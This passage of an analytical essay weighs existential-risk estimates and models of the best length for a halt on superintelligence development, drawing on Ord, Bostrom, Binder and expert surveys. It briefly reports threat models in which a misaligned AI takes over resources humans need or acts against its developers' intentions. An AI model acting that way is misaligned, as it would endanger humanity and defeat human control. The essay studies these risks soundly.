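Agreement between estimates is weak evidence too. Aird warns that many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers or talked at length. Ord's total of 17 percent is close to the median of 19 percent from an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. But people who attend such conferences tend to be unusually worried about these risks, and the survey question covered only extinction. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who has worked with Ord on many of these questions, put the total existential risk for this century at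 1 percent.

Ord has since said whether some risks have risen or fallen, but he has not revised his numerical estimates. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024, he judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were well below the worst scenario, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

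He thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it.

Ord saw changes in pandemic risk in both directions. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, while the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten. But scientists were still deliberately making pathogens deadlier or more contagious for research, and governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He gave no new risk estimates because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and did not think any risk had changed that much.

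### Experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether debate would bring people's views closer together. The participants were 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or existential risk, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results.

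The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9 percent. The two groups were much further apart on extinction, which the organizers defined as the population falling below 5,000. The table below compares their medians with Ord's estimates and those from the 2008 survey.

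| | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 2008 survey: extinction by 2100 | Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 17% | 19% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Each group had some reason to distrust the other's estimates. The experts may have chosen their fields because they were already worried. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may be poor practice for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

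The gap matters less to the argument about a ban than it seems to, because the superforecasters were more optimistic about the other risks as well as AI. Taking AI out of each group's total leaves about 3 percent for the experts and 0.6 percent for the superforecasters, or roughly 0.04 and 0.008 percent a year. These figures are rough because medians do not subtract exactly. With each group's own AI estimate as the step risk, a permanent ban would become the more dangerous choice after about 80 years for the experts and 50 years for the superforecasters. The comparison depends on the size of the AI risk relative to the others, so someone who thinks all existential risks are ten times smaller than Ord does has no reason, from that alone, to be more or less favorable to a ban.

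### The risk from AI

People who expect a large risk from superintelligence usually reason from its likely goals. According to McAleese's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and more resources would be useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal might take over the resources that humans need to live. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, replies that superintelligent machines would have no inherent desire to preserve themselves. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so neither side can cite a record of successes and failures.

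In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome.

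The respondents were experts on AI, but few of them were experts on forecasting or on the safety of systems that do not yet exist. They also answered before the rapid advances of the past three years. More recently, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard University, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper lists progress in AI and a change in the question's wording among the likely reasons for the difference from 2023. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most AI researchers, so this result is not good evidence that expert opinion has moved from 5 percent to 50.

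Prominent individuals' estimates of the risk from AI range from nearly zero to nearly 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at under 0.01 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, puts it above 80 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk at 10 to 30 percent.

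Some of these numbers are estimates of different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that "doom" can mean extinction, a wider existential catastrophe, or permanent disempowerment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as giving a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic a 10 to 25 percent probability that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A disaster could fit both descriptions without being existential.

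*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46 percent. According to Aird's database, he estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI, narrowly defined, reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 percent. The two figures need not conflict, because the earlier one leaves out other ways AI could go wrong. Christiano called his 2019 numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

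A 75 percent figure that has circulated more recently comes from the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, which used it in a worked example in its proposals for slowing development. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains that it is the chance of an irreversible loss of human control during a transition at full speed. The transition starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends about 18 months later with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the risk is spread evenly over those months, the hazard is about 8 percent a month.

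The step risk of building superintelligence depends on the speed of development, so 75 percent should not be used for every speed. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then goes through the same stages of development, lowers the risk to 8 percent. That result holds only if safety research is productive enough, which Gan treats as the central unknown. The model uses the AI Futures Project's judgments as inputs, so its results are not independent evidence about how dangerous AI is.

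### Estimates that already assume AI

Ord estimated the risks of the coming century as he expected it to unfold, so his 10 percent for AI allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. If he thought there was an even chance that someone would build it by 2120, his estimate of the risk from building it would be about 20 percent. A person comparing going ahead with a ban, under which nobody would build it, needs this second number.

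Ord's AI estimate also accounts for the safety work he expects people to do. McAleese, who points this out, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022, with little of that work done, would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The scope of Ord's "unaligned AI" entry is also unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* asks whether it covers only a system that seizes control, or also people misusing an obedient system and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If it leaves out misuse and gradual transfer, the total risk that a ban on AI could prevent is larger than 10 percent.

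The non-AI entries have the same problem, and they could be too low or too high. Suppose there is an even chance that a successful superintelligence arrives halfway through the century and removes all the other risks. Ord's 8 percent would then cover only 75 years of exposure on average, and the same yearly risk over a full century without AI would come to about 11 percent. Suppose instead that a third of the risk from engineered pandemics comes from AI systems helping people make pathogens. If a ban prevented that help, the combined risk would fall to about 7 percent.

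## How long should AI wait if the aim is humanity's survival?

A year of waiting improves humanity's chance of survival only if it removes more risk from AI than it adds from everything else. So the best length for a halt depends on the size of the risks and on how fast research makes superintelligence safer to build. In 2021, Binder published a model of this trade-off that Bostrom describes as "minimalist". The only goal in the model is for humanity to reach a successful launch of superintelligence, so deaths from illness or old age during the wait do not count against waiting, and neither does a delay in settling space.

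### The survival model

Suppose humanity could build superintelligence whenever it chose. Its chance of survival would depend on the background hazard *h*, the step risk *p*₀ of launching today, and the rate of safety progress *r*. This rate is roughly the share of the remaining step risk that research removes each year. If *r* is 5 percent, a step risk of 50 percent falls to about 48 percent after one year and 30 percent after ten.

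The chance of getting through *T* years without a background catastrophe is *e*^(−*hT*), which is almost the same as (1 − *h*)^*T* when *h* is small. By then the step risk has fallen to *p*₀ · *e*^(−*rT*). Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its overall chance is the product of the two:

chance of survival = *e*^(−*hT*) × (1 − *p*₀ · *e*^(−*rT*))

Waiting lowers the chance that humanity survives until AI is launched, but raises the chance that the launch succeeds. Under the model's assumptions, a successful launch ends the background hazard, so humanity faces no existential risk afterward.

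Suppose the step risk has fallen to *p* and humanity is considering waiting one more year before launch. Research during that year would lower the step risk by about *r* × *p*. The background hazard would lower the chance of survival by about *h* × (1 − *p*), because a background catastrophe changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *r* × *p* is greater than *h* × (1 − *p*), which means *p* is greater than *h* / (*h* + *r*). Humanity should therefore launch when the step risk falls to *h* / (*h* + *r*), or at once if it is already lower.

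### How long the wait would be

McAleese's guess of a 50 percent risk from a superintelligence built in 2022 can serve as *p*₀. Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, close to the yearly equivalent of Ord's estimates for everything except AI, and safety research reduces the AI risk by 5 percent a year. Humanity should then launch when the AI risk falls to 0.001 / 0.051, or about 2 percent. That takes about 65 years, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 92 percent, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch.

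If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, humanity should launch AI once the launch risk falls to about 17 percent, because waiting longer would add more risk than it removes. That takes about 22 years and gives humanity about a 67 percent chance of survival. The table shows these cases and several others, all with an initial AI risk of 50 percent.

| Background hazard per year | Safety progress per year | AI risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of survival |
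|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 110 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 65 years | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 22 years | 67% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 23 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | none | 50% |

In the last row, waiting gains nothing because research removes risk no faster than the background hazard adds it. As safety progress slows, the best wait first grows from 23 years to 65 and then 170, but below a certain rate of progress the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom found the same pattern in his own models, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favored an early launch.

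If safety progress is 5 percent a year, doubling the initial risk *p*₀ adds only about 14 years to the best wait, because research halves the risk in that time. At that rate of progress, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and an initial risk of 95 percent, close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the best wait is 78 years and humanity's chance of survival is about 91 percent. If safety progress is only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is about 640 years and the chance of survival is 26 percent. So a person who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone has reason to want a halt of many centuries only if they also expect safety research to be very slow.

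A high background hazard can shorten the best wait from decades to a few years. *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, gives its author's guesses of about a 20 percent chance that AI destroys the world and a more than 50 percent chance that without AI humanity will be dead or in steep decline within a century. A 50 percent chance over a century is about 0.7 percent a year. If safety work cuts the risk from AI by 5 percent a year, the best wait is ten years, which raises the chance of survival only from 80 to 82 percent. This fits the post's view that short, well-planned pauses could help a lot but that never getting AI would be grim. But a steep decline is not always an existential catastrophe, and if only half of the 50 percent is existential risk, the best wait is 26 years.

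In the 65-year case, launching AI 35 years too early lowers the chance of survival by about 6 percentage points, while launching it 35 years too late lowers it by less than 2. This is because the AI risk is still falling quickly in the early decades, while the background hazard builds up slowly throughout. A government that is unsure of the right date but fairly confident in these hazard and progress rates should therefore prefer to launch too late rather than too early.

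Governments, however, may base their decisions on the risk to their own state rather than the risk to humanity. For example, a state that fears a nuclear attack might put its yearly chance of being destroyed at 1 percent, even if the hazard to humanity is only 0.1 percent. To maximize its own chance of survival, it would launch AI after 22 years, when the risk from AI would still be 17 percent. Humanity's chance of survival would then be about 82 percent, ten percentage points lower than if the state had waited until the best date for humanity.

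The waiting times include any years before superintelligence becomes possible. If nobody could build it for another 20 years, a 65-year wait would require a halt of only about 45 years, provided safety research continued at the same rate before and during the halt.

### Permanent bans and negligible risks

A permanent ban means waiting forever. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and the step risk is 50 percent, a ban is safer than an immediate launch for about the first 690 years (see the earlier break-even calculation).

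An immediate launch is a poor comparison, however, if humanity could also wait and then launch. In the 65-year case, the chance of survival under a permanent ban falls below the 92 percent of the well-timed launch after about 85 years. A constant hazard eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain, so over a long enough period even a launch with a 1 percent chance of success offers better odds than the ban. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival under the ban falls to 1 percent after about 4,600 years. The hazard is unlikely to stay constant for that long, so the model is more useful for the next century than for choosing between a ban and a launch that would almost certainly fail.

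Some advocates of caution want AI to be almost perfectly safe before anyone goes ahead. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that people should develop AI slowly enough to make its existential risk negligible, for example "under 0.001% per century". That limit is a tenth of Ord's estimate of the total natural risk, which McAleese gives as about 1 in 10,000 per century.

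Hendrycks and colleagues give a continuing rate of risk, while the model has a single risk at launch. If humanity waited until the launch risk fell to 0.001 percent, with the same hazard of 0.1 percent and safety progress of 5 percent, it would wait about 216 years. Its chance of survival would be about 81 percent, compared with 92 percent for the 65-year wait. Research during the extra 150 years would remove the last 2 percentage points of AI risk, but the chance of surviving the wait would fall by about 13 points.

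The standard would do little harm if the background hazard were much lower. At 0.01 percent a year, a 216-year wait gives a 98 percent chance of survival, within a percentage point of the best possible. Faster safety progress would also reduce the harm. At 20 percent a year, research would reach the standard in about 54 years, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 95 percent, two points below the best possible. So the call to make the risk negligible first is reasonable for someone who thinks the world is fairly safe without AI or that safety research will go quickly.

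Hendrycks and colleagues defend delay against technologists who argue that humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled with each year of waiting. They reply that humanity could lose the whole cosmos if it goes extinct. This reply, which resembles Bostrom's reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, is a good answer to the argument about lost time, but it does not address the possibility that humanity goes extinct from some other cause during the delay.

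### One percentage point a year

McAleese guessed that each year of research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. A risk of 50 percent would then take about 50 years to fall to about 1 in 1,000, the level at which he counted the problem as solved. State risks such as nuclear war and climate change add only about 0.003 percent a year on Ord's figures, roughly 300 times less than a year of research would remove. Over a thousand years they would add up to about 3 percent, and McAleese concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could delay superintelligence that long without much additional danger.

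McAleese's answer changed when he included the step risks of other technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Ord's estimates imply that these risks amount to 0.09 percent a year. At that rate, one more year of delay would still remove about 11 times as much risk as it added, but a thousand years would leave humanity with about a 41 percent chance of survival. McAleese therefore thought a delay of hundreds or thousands of years would probably be unwise, although another year might well be worth it.

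McAleese's own figures imply that the best wait is about 50 years. Until AI risk is almost gone, each year of research lowers it by one percentage point, which is much more than the yearly risk from other existential hazards. After that, further research has almost no AI risk left to remove. Humanity would have about a 95.5 percent chance of surviving both the 50-year wait and the launch of the AI.

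His rule of thumb slightly overstates the case for speed. He wrote that people should accelerate superintelligence if each year without it added more than about 1 percent of existential risk. But if a launch has a 50 percent chance of failure, half of the background catastrophes would only prevent launches that would have failed anyway. The yearly risk would have to exceed about 2 percent before launching immediately was better than waiting a year to improve the odds of success by one percentage point.

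McAleese was quite uncertain about how fast safety research would progress. Returns might diminish as people solve the easier problems first, but more researchers and more relevant AI systems to study could speed up progress. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out, and added that even irregular progress has an average rate. But an average rate is not enough to set a launch date. If research removes 40 points of risk in the first 20 years and only 10 in the next 30, the average is still one point a year, but each later year of waiting removes much less risk than each earlier one.

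Binder's model already includes diminishing returns of this kind. If research reduces risk at a rate of 5 percent a year, a risk that starts at 50 percent falls by about 2.4 percentage points in the first year but by only 0.1 points in the sixty-fifth. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to build advanced AI, also assumes diminishing returns to research time.

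Research could also stop reducing the risk before it is near zero. Suppose research can never remove the last 10 points of a 50 percent risk, but reduces the other 40 points by 5 percent a year. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait hardly changes, at 62 years, but the chance of survival falls from 92 to 83 percent. A halt would still help a great deal, but the risk would never become negligible, so a halt meant to last until it did would never end.

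### Hazards that change during the wait

The model uses a constant background hazard. Long waits would be safer than the table shows if the hazard fell as people steadily got better at controlling weapons and pathogens, and more dangerous if new technologies raised it, as Bostrom expects.

A single dangerous invention can matter more than the average rate of risk. Suppose state risks are only 0.003 percent a year, but another technology will arrive on a known date with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, which superintelligence could prevent. Safety progress is again 5 percent a year and the initial AI risk is 50 percent. If the other technology is 40 years away, humanity should launch superintelligence just before it arrives. The AI risk will have fallen to about 7 percent by then, so humanity's chance of survival will be about 93 percent. If humanity waits past that date, its chance will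 be at most about 92 percent.

If the same technology is only 20 years away, the risk from AI will still be about 18 percent when that technology arrives. Launching superintelligence first gives an 82 percent chance of survival, while facing the other technology and launching superintelligence much later gives about 92 percent. Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies therefore works only if humanity has had enough time to make superintelligence safer than those technologies. McAleese favors slowing the other technologies as well, which would provide some of that time.

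AI systems already in use are another hazard during a halt, because most proposed bans would leave many of them running. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats this as a state risk, because each month of use is another chance for people to misuse a model or for the model to act against its developers' intentions. If existing models added 0.4 percent a year to a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best wait would fall from 65 years to about 34. The best length for a halt therefore depends on how dangerous AI is when the halt begins and on whether the most capable models stay in use.

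### If success does not end the danger

The model also assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove every other existential risk. If it would remove only part of the background hazard, one can replace *h* in the rule with that part, because humanity would face the rest with or without superintelligence.

In the main example, the best wait is 65 years if superintelligence would eliminate a hazard of 0.1 percent, about 78 years if it would cut the hazard to 0.05 percent, and about 110 years if it would remove only a tenth of it. If it would remove none, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who doubts that AI would do much about pandemics or nuclear war should therefore favor a longer halt, even if they agree with others about the dangers of AI itself.

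### Can safety research advance during a halt?

All the calculations in favor of waiting depend on safety research continuing through the halt. If that research achieved nothing, a 65-year halt would leave humanity with a 47 percent chance of survival, slightly worse than the 50 percent from launching at once. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how productive this research is.

In the debate that *Pause For Thought* covers, Nora Belrose argued that researchers need advanced models to experiment on. In her view, theoretical work from before such models existed, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was mostly wrong and left the field with ideas that still confuse it. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right, and had even described something like the direction of current research. *Pause For Thought* says that some of the theory was useful, but that most of Bostrom's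 guesses about practical research now look outdated.

Even if Belrose is right about that early work, it is limited evidence about a halt that begins now. Bostrom was writing in 2014 about systems that did not exist in any form. Researchers in a halt could study today's models, which are much closer to the systems they worry about. Dario Amodei has written that AI is ahead of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and is advancing quickly. If so, researchers could probably spend several years catching up with existing models, but it is much less clear that they could do so for 65 years.

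McAleese gives a reason to expect such safety work to become less valuable. Many safety experiments require particular AI models, and the results may not carry over if the first superintelligence has a different design. Research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because people can be more confident about how it will be built. More capable models may also follow instructions better, which would make some safety problems easier. A long halt that froze AI development would delay both benefits.

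AI companies make a related argument for staying at the frontier. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside one such company, argues that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". The company has an obvious commercial interest in believing this. The argument is also stronger against a company pausing alone than against a general halt, because the essay is about the danger of falling behind other developers. If everyone stopped at once, today's best models would remain the best.

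The rate of progress would also depend on what a halt allowed. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop developers from modifying or fine-tuning the leading models until the new department was ready, and many safety experiments involve doing just that. Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety research in case it also made AI more capable, which would slow the work much as drug regulation slows medicine. A halt that moved computing power from building new models to safety research might instead speed it up. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual during a pause of that kind, but only half as fast if customers get all the computing power. These figures are assumptions, but they illustrate how two halts of the same length could have very different effects.

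If safety research requires frontier systems, the best time to pause may be just before AI becomes dangerous. *Pause For Thought* calls this a "surgical pause". Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until the first system capable of superintelligence exists, then a burst lasting weeks or months as researchers test the real system. Fast progress might continue for another year or so, then slow as the easier problems ran out. A commenter in *anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, an online discussion, guessed that the risk might be about 40 percent with a token safety effort and 20 percent if a fairly competent developer ran a one-year pause well, but had "very low confidence" in the numbers. If the risk instead fell by 5 percent of its current level each year, halving it would take about 14 years.

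A short late pause could therefore provide much of the benefit of a long early one. Suppose AI poses a 50 percent risk to humanity's survival. Research reduces the remaining risk by only 1 percent a year before the final system exists, but can halve it in a single year once the system does. If other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, a late one-year pause alone raises humanity's chance of survival from 50 to about 75 percent. Adding an earlier halt of about 100 years, the best length in this case, raises it only to about 82 percent. Those seven points would still be worth having if survival were all that mattered and the earlier halt could be maintained without other drawbacks.

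A late pause also requires developers and governments to recognize the right moment. *Pause For Thought* acknowledges that they may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI. If they stop a few years too early, they lose some of the benefit of studying the final system, but if they wait too long, they may no longer be able to pause.

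## Does the answer change if only people alive today count?

Most people now alive would die during a 65-year wait, the best choice in the main example so far. That does not matter if humanity's survival is the only aim. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom instead takes the person-affecting view, which counts only how long and how well existing people live. On this view, launching superintelligence much sooner usually makes sense, at a risk that would be reckless if humanity's survival came first.

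### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without it, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If it is launched, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

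If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. Launching raises life expectancy if that is more than 40 years, so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold falls if the benefits are smaller. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If a tenth of humanity got the full 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77 percent.

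The 97 percent figure compares launching only with never launching, so even assuming the full benefits, it doesn't justify launching at that risk. At 97 percent, an immediate launch gives people an average of 42 years. If safety research cut the risk by 5 percent a year, waiting 22 years would give them about 560. The calculation also treats failure as instant death, which leaves out futures where people live on in misery or servitude, and it gives no weight to the generations that would never exist.

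### The best wait for existing people

Bostrom then lets people choose the launch date. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). As before, *p*₀ is the step risk today and *r* the rate of safety progress. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln( *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) )

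If the logarithm is zero or negative, they should launch at once.

The formula comes from weighing the gains and losses from waiting one more year when the step risk has fallen to *p*. People gain a year of ordinary life, and research raises the chance of a successful launch by *r* × *p*. But a fraction *m*₀ of them die before the launch, and each loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1,400 years of life. These gains and losses balance when *p* equals (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

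With a step risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, the risk reaches that balance after about nine years, at about 32 percent. If the launch happened then, people could expect about 770 more years of life, compared with 700 from an immediate launch and about 300 from a 65-year wait.

Ordinary death accounts for almost all of the gap between nine years and 65. In the survival model, waiting carried a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Here, it carries a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying from any cause, 25 times as high. After 65 years at that rate, only about a fifth of today's population would be left to benefit. However, humanity's chance of survival would be about 67 percent with the earlier launch, compared with 92 percent after the longer wait.

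Bostrom's 2.5 percent death rate is too high for a short wait. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. The 2.5 percent rate gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, although most young people will not die for decades. If the death rate stayed at 0.75 percent, the best wait would be about 29 years. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is between nine and 29 years.

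### Impatience, better lives and caution

Many people care less about benefits that are far off. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years is worth about as much as 18. This discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97 percent to about 44 percent. An impatient person has less reason to gamble on living for centuries and should wait longer for safety research. If that research made no progress and the risk was 50 percent, an impatient person should never launch the AI, so counting only people alive today can also support a permanent ban.

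The effect of impatience can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, because delay then postpones the better life. Risk aversion favors waiting. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He models this aversion with a curve from health economics, in which each extra year of life adds a little less value than the one before.

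The table applies his formulas to the same example, with a 50 percent initial risk and safety progress of 5 percent a year.

| What counts | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9 years | 32% |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 15 years | 23% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 6 years | 38% |
| The same, with life ten times as good after launch | 3 months | 49% |
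| Life twice as good, discounting and risk aversion | 9 years | 32% |

### The old and the young

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. With the same 50 percent risk, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, and should still want one at any risk up to about 66 percent. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 15 years.

Many ethicists think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

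The argument weakens if a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Priority would then go to the young, who might die in a failed launch before reaching that age. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because many old people do not seem to share it. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He also thinks old age seems to offer little mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

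### Why Bostrom favors a short pause near the end

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once a system capable of superintelligence exists. In one of his scenarios, research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. A 50 percent risk would fall to about 26 percent in the first 16 months, but only to about 20 percent over the next five years.

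The best pause in this case is 16 months. It is under four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, and a little over six years if the initial risk is 80 percent or more. These rates are assumptions, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. It is best to wait while research is reducing risk quickly, and to launch when that progress slows.

If the capable system is still ten years away and developers could build it sooner, Bostrom's model favors building it quickly and then pausing before launch, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a 50 percent initial risk and 5 percent yearly progress before the system exists, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for the same 16 months, and launch almost nine years before it would otherwise have existed.

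The advice to hurry depends on the person-affecting view much more than the advice to pause does. Ten years of research would cut the launch risk from 26 percent to about 16 percent, while a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year would add only about 1 percent over the decade. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would therefore keep both the ten years of research and the pause.

Bostrom also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is but can test it. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years because good results let developers launch earlier. Developers who can test should therefore decide when to launch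 as results come in, rather than fix a date in advance.

### How much risk could growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth gained so far. At 1 percent a year, for example, the total risk would be about 10 percent over ten years and about 33 percent over 40 years.

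The best time to stop depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer. Someone who thought this would make life 20 percent better should accept at most a 17 percent risk of death to get it, and someone who thought it would make life only 5 percent better should accept at most about a 5 percent risk.

Jones found that the planner would tolerate a much larger total risk if AI also reduced mortality. Someone who already has plenty to spend may gain little from more money but a lot from more years of life. If every year of life counts equally, doubling a person's remaining lifespan is worth a risk of up to 50 percent. The case for accepting a large extinction risk for the sake of existing people therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

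### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Although he has learned a great deal from Bostrom's earlier work, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a convenient defense, in which Bostrom can publish a case for rushing ahead and, if anyone objects, say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

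Bostrom gave much the same answer when a commenter on the paper's online version made a similar charge. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth analyzing separately. He had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers. The commenter also predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for speed, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible. The paper states its moral assumption at the start and in its conclusion, but people can easily quote its analogy with surgery without mentioning that assumption.

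Häggström also doubts that people want the bargain in Bostrom's models. He thinks the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. If such a person cared only about years of life, they would have to value 1,400 more years barely 1 percent more than 40. More likely, they either do not believe the offer or care about things other than their own lifespan.

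Even if most people would accept the gamble, someone would have to decide on behalf of those who refused. Häggström thinks developers should get the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Bostrom replied to a related comment that one can study the consequences of a choice regardless of who ought to make it, and that the matter will probably not be settled by the most legitimate process. That reasonably defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk. By Bostrom's own figures, the old and the young want different launch dates, so any date would override many people's interests.

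### Killing most people to help a few

Another criticism of the now-or-never model concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the remaining 3 percent living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

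Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. This is a good answer to the 97 percent figure. But launching is also the recommended choice in his later models at substantial risks, such as 32 percent in the main example. And a developer who launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone does more than allow technology to advance.

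### Children and the survival of humanity

Bostrom also considers that people care about others. A grandmother might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have many years ahead of them even without superintelligence. But her grandchildren might want an earlier one for her sake, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

Bostrom's models count only people who already exist, so they would show no loss if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life. A commenter argued that practically any politician would call that a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he has left for possible future work. He also said that governments in practice put much more weight on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.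 Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the most straightforward way.

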